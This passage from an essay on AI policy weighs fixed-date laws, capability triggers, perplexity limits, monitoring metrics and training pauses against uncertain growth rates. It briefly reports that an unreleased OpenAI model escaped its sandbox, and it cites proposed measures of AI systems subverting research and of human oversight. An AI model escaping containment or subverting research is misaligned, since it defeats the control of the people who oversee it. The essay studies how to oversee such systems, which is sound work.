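Planners can prepare for AI risks without knowing which forecast is right. In the earlier calculation, a safeguard that would prevent half of a loss of 100 justifies spending up to 5, even if the chance of reaching the threshold is only 10%. Someone who accepts the survey's median of 2047 may therefore still have good reason to prepare for 2027.

### What happens if the curve is misjudged

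A law that takes effect on a set date is easy to plan for and needs no measure of capability, but it can come too late if AI grows faster than expected. If legislators allow two years and expect a doubling time of seven months, they expect capability to grow 11-fold before the law takes effect. If the doubling time is instead 3.6 months, capability grows about 100-fold. If AI levels off, the law takes effect in plenty of time but may impose costs for no benefit.

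Rules that take effect when a model reaches a certain capability adjust automatically to the speed of progress, and they require little work if AI never gets that far. But to leave enough time, the trigger has to be well below the danger threshold. If capability doubles every four months, a trigger that starts a one-year project should be set at an eighth of the threshold.

The main weakness of a trigger for action is measurement, because a trigger works poorly if people are still arguing about the measurement when it is time to act. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR judged that the company's public report in August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, after reading METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

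According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki proposed in November that developers agree on shared limits and not cross them until they could monitor AI behaviour better. The limits would be based on log-perplexity and other measures. OpenAI uses log-perplexity to measure how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. On OpenAI's internal data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began solving open mathematics problems about 0.76. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70.

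Pachocki acknowledges that companies use different data, that reasoning improves capability without lowering perplexity, and that nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when perplexity hardly changed. Not knowing the lowest possible perplexity is the same problem as not knowing the ceiling of the S-curve.

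Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. They include how researchers spend their time, how often AI influences high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems subvert the research process. No single measure is reliable, but some combinations of results would be worrying, such as companies giving AI more important decisions while finding more defects in its work. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, which might make companies more willing to share commercially sensitive figures.

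Monitoring could reveal an acceleration before it shows up in public models, and would waste little money if AI levelled off. But monitoring doesn't slow AI growth by itself, so it needs a rule for what happens when the measurements look bad.

Amodei's second essay proposes making companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the wait would last roughly 60 to 90 days, and regulators could extend it or block the training or use of models whose safeguards didn't match their capabilities. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, during which it may still use a new model for safety and security research.

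The length of the wait before capabilities researchers can use a new model makes a big difference. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training a new internal model about every six weeks. If the wait applied to all of them, 60 to 90 days would keep these researchers one or two generations behind. With a 14-day wait, they would usually have the newest model for about four of the six weeks before the next one.

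If progress is faster than expected, pacing gives safeguards time to catch up. Pacing would do more harm than monitoring if AI was about to level off anyway, because it would delay useful products and research. That harm would be limited if regulators could end the pacing quickly.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Its largest planned run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In September OpenAI announced another pause, covering training and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. It isn't clear whether that pause is fully over. OpenAI also stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according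 to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next leading model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wants to protect its models better against theft and improve their alignment, and says it wasn't responding to a particular incident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety-related work and that existing products remain available. Smaller research projects are also continuing. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and has also held back the general release of some advanced models.

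A six-week delay is short even at the current pace of progress. If it postponed all of Anthropic's progress by six weeks, its models' time horizons would be about 23% shorter on any given date, assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months. Gaining one of the extra years that Amodei wants would take almost nine such delays.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that outsiders can verify even this much. Only Anthropic knows the original schedule and decides when to resume. It had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and it kept releasing products. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Outside evaluators could check future delays, but Mowshowitz says they haven't yet received the full employee-like access the companies promised.

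OpenAI published its own proposal for shared safety standards, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. The proposal supports continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Agreement between the two leading companies makes a coordinated slowdown more plausible. But competitors may need the government's permission to agree on limits, since Infobae reports that Amodei's plan for coordination requires an exemption from American antitrust law.

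### A chosen slowdown and a natural ceiling

A deliberate slowdown and a natural ceiling can look the same on a chart of public models. At a natural ceiling, more chips and effort bring little improvement, but during a deliberate slowdown developers can still go faster, and their means to do so may keep growing. If a company stops its largest training runs for a year while its computing power grows fourfold, it can restart with a run four times as large. Capability may then jump most of the way back to the old trend. The pause gives people a year to prepare, but they may face a larger jump when it ends.

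A limit on what the present method can achieve applies to everyone who uses it, while a voluntary slowdown applies only to the companies that take part. If the leading companies slow down and others don't, those others catch up, and the leaders come under pressure to speed up again.

Deliberate slowdowns will also make it harder to tell where AI is on its curve. Someone who fits an S-curve to the models released in 2027 might mistake Anthropic's delay for an approaching ceiling. Withheld models could mislead them further, because public capability would level off while the strongest internal systems kept improving. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that, after Amodei's first essay, Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow down but companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Outsiders would need to know how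 well unreleased models perform and how much computing power their developers are using to tell withheld progress from a real ceiling.
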